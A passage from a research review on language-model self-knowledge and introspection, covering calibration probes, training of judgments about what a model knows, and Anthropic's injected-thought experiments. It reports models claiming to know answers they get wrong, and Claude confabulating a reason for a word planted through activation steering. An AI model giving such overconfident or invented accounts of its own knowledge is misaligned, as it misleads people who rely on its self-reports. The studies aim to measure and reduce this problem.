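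Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, argue that answers and confidence come from largely the same components. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe to estimate the share that would be right, a quantity called P(IK), for "probability that I know". The probe used the last layer's vector at the end of the question. They then ran causal tracing on eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, blanking out the subject's name instead of adding noise to it. If the same components produce both results, each restoration should recover the same share of each:

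(m_restored − m_damaged) / (m_clean − m_damaged) = (p_restored − p_damaged) / (p_clean − p_damaged)

Here m is the probability of the right answer and p is the probe's estimate. For most of the questions Teplica and colleagues analysed, this rule explained over 60 per cent of the variance in m across locations. They also switched off one attention or MLP layer at a time. Layers that mattered more for accuracy tended to matter more for the probe, and the match was significantly better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set.

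Some of this overlap was almost inevitable, since the probe reads the same vector that the model turns into the first word of its answer. Researchers also trained the probe on correctness, so its estimate is not the model's own report. Still, the overlap makes a completely separate source of confidence less likely, at least for estimates of this kind. It also shows how an estimate can mislead when it shares a route with the answer. When a model was confidently wrong about which instrument Terence Blanchard plays, the probe's estimate may have followed the route that led to the wrong answer.

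### When a model learns new facts

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on trivia and tested them on other questions. Accuracy rose in all seven, but in six of them self-judgment became worse at separating questions the model got right from those it got wrong. If self-judgment directly reflected whether retrieval works, it should have improved, or at least kept up, as the models learned new facts.

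| Model | Accuracy before | Change, in points | AUROC before | After fact training | After added judgment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | +2 | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | +6 | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | +12 | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | +7 | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | +6 | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | +4 | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
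| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | +2 | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Only the 3-billion-parameter model had a large drop. The two smallest were already near 0.5, so they could not fall much further. Training only the judgment improved it in all seven models and changed accuracy by at most 3 points, except in the smallest model, where accuracy fell by 14.

Training can therefore change a model's judgments about what it knows without a matching change in its answers, or the reverse. This counts against the simplest view, that "yes" directly reflects successful retrieval. But the judgments could still depend on retrieval through a learned rule that no longer fits after the update, just as the readings of a thermometer with the wrong scale still depend on the temperature. The evidence for separate mechanisms would be stronger if removing one component damaged only the judgments and removing another damaged only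 the answers.

To keep a model's self-judgment accurate as it learned new facts, Fu and colleagues put the facts and the self-judgment in separate adapters. They trained the fact adapter on the model's own responses, correcting only the wrong answers, and saved versions of it during training. They then trained the judgment adapter on all of these versions, so that the correct reply to "can you answer this?" changed as the model learned. Finally, they rewarded the model for reasoning, judging whether it could answer, and then either answering or explaining why it couldn't.

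On new trivia questions, the full method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 67.2 to 69.2 per cent and the AUROC of its judgments about whether it could answer from 0.688 to 0.809. Ordinary fact training lowered accuracy to 54.6 per cent and AUROC to 0.519. An existing method reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model without any update, so the full method's advantage lies mainly in keeping the judgments current as the model learns new facts. Over three rounds of new facts, the AUROC of a judgment adapter trained only in the first round fell from 0.798 to 0.754, while that of an adapter retrained each round stayed near 0.80. After the full method, the model still classified 43 per cent of the questions it got wrong as ones it could answer.

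### Rewarding models for knowing what they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models a trivia question in one conversation and whether they knew the answer in another. They scored the match with a measure from psychology:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when right) − Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when wrong)

where Φ⁻¹ has the same meaning as before. A model that always says yes gets no credit, however accurate its answers are. The two shares in the table follow from the accuracy and error rates that Park and colleagues report:

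| Model | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

All three commercial models, from late 2025, claimed to know the answers to most of the questions they got wrong. Gemini 3 Flash answered nearly 93 per cent of the questions correctly, so its claims to know the answer were usually right, but they gave little indication of whether it would get a particular question right.

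Park and colleagues trained each model by making many copies with small random changes to the weights and moving the original towards the copies that scored best. A copy earned 2 points for a "yes" with a right answer, nothing for a "yes" with a wrong answer, and 1 point for a "no" either way. This raised d′ to between 0.89 and 1.02 in all five small open models they trained. The improvement carried over to a prompt that allowed the model to reply "I don't know". With Qwen2.5 3B, the choice between answering and declining matched what the model knew 78 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent.

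They also tried to rule out judgments based on familiarity. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of a set of questions about fictional events, then trained its self-judgment on ordinary trivia. On the fictional questions, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. But the model answered about half of these questions correctly, presumably mostly the half it had studied. If so, having seen a question before would be an excellent clue that it knew the answer. The test rules out familiarity from pretraining but not from the lessons on fictional events.

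### Asking a model whether it meant what it said

Models also report on where their replies came from. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic researchers showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. They filled in the reply themselves with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 usually said it was an accident.

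They then repeated the test after adding a vector for "bread" to the model's activations at the sentence, before the reply. The model tended to accept the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. They tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, using the vector for a random other word as a control. Adding the matching vector after the reply didn't have the same effect. The model therefore seems to check the word against its earlier activations, which hold something like the word it was going to say.

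Like human source monitoring, Claude's judgment is an inference, and tampering with the evidence can change it. But people in source-monitoring experiments decide whether they saw, heard or imagined something, while Claude only had to decide whether a word was its own. "Sweden" would be a model's own word whether the model retrieved it or inferred it from the sound of a name.

The ability is also unreliable and depends on the setting. In a related test, the researchers planted a concept in Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Even with the best settings, the model detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time, though it never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. The researchers used few prompts and a kind of interference that does not occur in normal use. They also didn't directly identify an internal representation of the model's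 own state.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that open models can also report when someone else has written their reply. The models were more confident when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's, partly because their own text was less surprising to them. Their explicit reports used a different mechanism from the one behind this difference in confidence, and it became active only just before the verdict.

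Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel are more sceptical in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). They argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a report to depend on internal states that the input doesn't reveal, and on a representation about those states, such as "my answer was produced by guessing". They repeated the injected-thought test on open models and added a condition in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. The models still couldn't distinguish prompting from injection when "manipulated by the prompt" was offered as another option, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

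That objection is weaker against the test with "bread", where the planted concept had to match the word. But a simple consistency check could produce the same replies even if the model had no representation of having intended the word.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues that is closer to recall. Models had to predict how strongly they held a stored fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it by naming Rome. Llama 3 70B chose the correct level out of three 46 per cent of the time. A classifier that received only the input vectors for "France" and "Rome" was correct 50 per cent of the time. The model could therefore have based its predictions on the names, perhaps on how common they are, without examining its own retrieval.

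### Whether a report could ever identify recall

None of these reports can show whether a model recalled an answer or reconstructed it well. The training by Fu and colleagues and by Park and colleagues rewards "yes" for right answers, however the model arrived at them. It would have rewarded "yes" for BERT's correct guess that Jean Marais spoke French, just as it would for a stored fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal depends partly on whether it recognises a name. Models' reports of having a word on the tip of their tongue didn't show whether they could recognise the word. Both findings are reasons not to take a report's wording as a description of the process behind it.

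In principle, a model's report could better distinguish recall from inference. Recalled facts and guesses about obscure subjects differ inside models, and training can evidently link yes-or-no replies to internal signals. Researchers could take a model trained on invented people, as in the proposed test of detectors, and teach it to label its answers "retrieved" or "inferred". The matched examples in that test would also keep the model from basing these labels merely on familiarity or likely correctness.

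To check that the labels describe the process, researchers would need to change the process while keeping the answer the same. Suppose a model has stored someone's birthplace, and the person's surname suggests the same country. If researchers removed the stored birthplace, the model could still infer the right country from the surname. Its report should then change from "retrieved" to "inferred" if the report depended on retrieval, but stay the same if it was based on the question or the answer. When both the stored fact and the surname contribute, an accurate report would indicate how much each contributed. Fu and colleagues' update experiment suggests that researchers would also need to repeat the test whenever the model learned new facts.

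They did not run a test of this kind, and neither did Park and colleagues or Anthropic. For now, a model's statement that it knows something is at best evidence that its answer is probably right.
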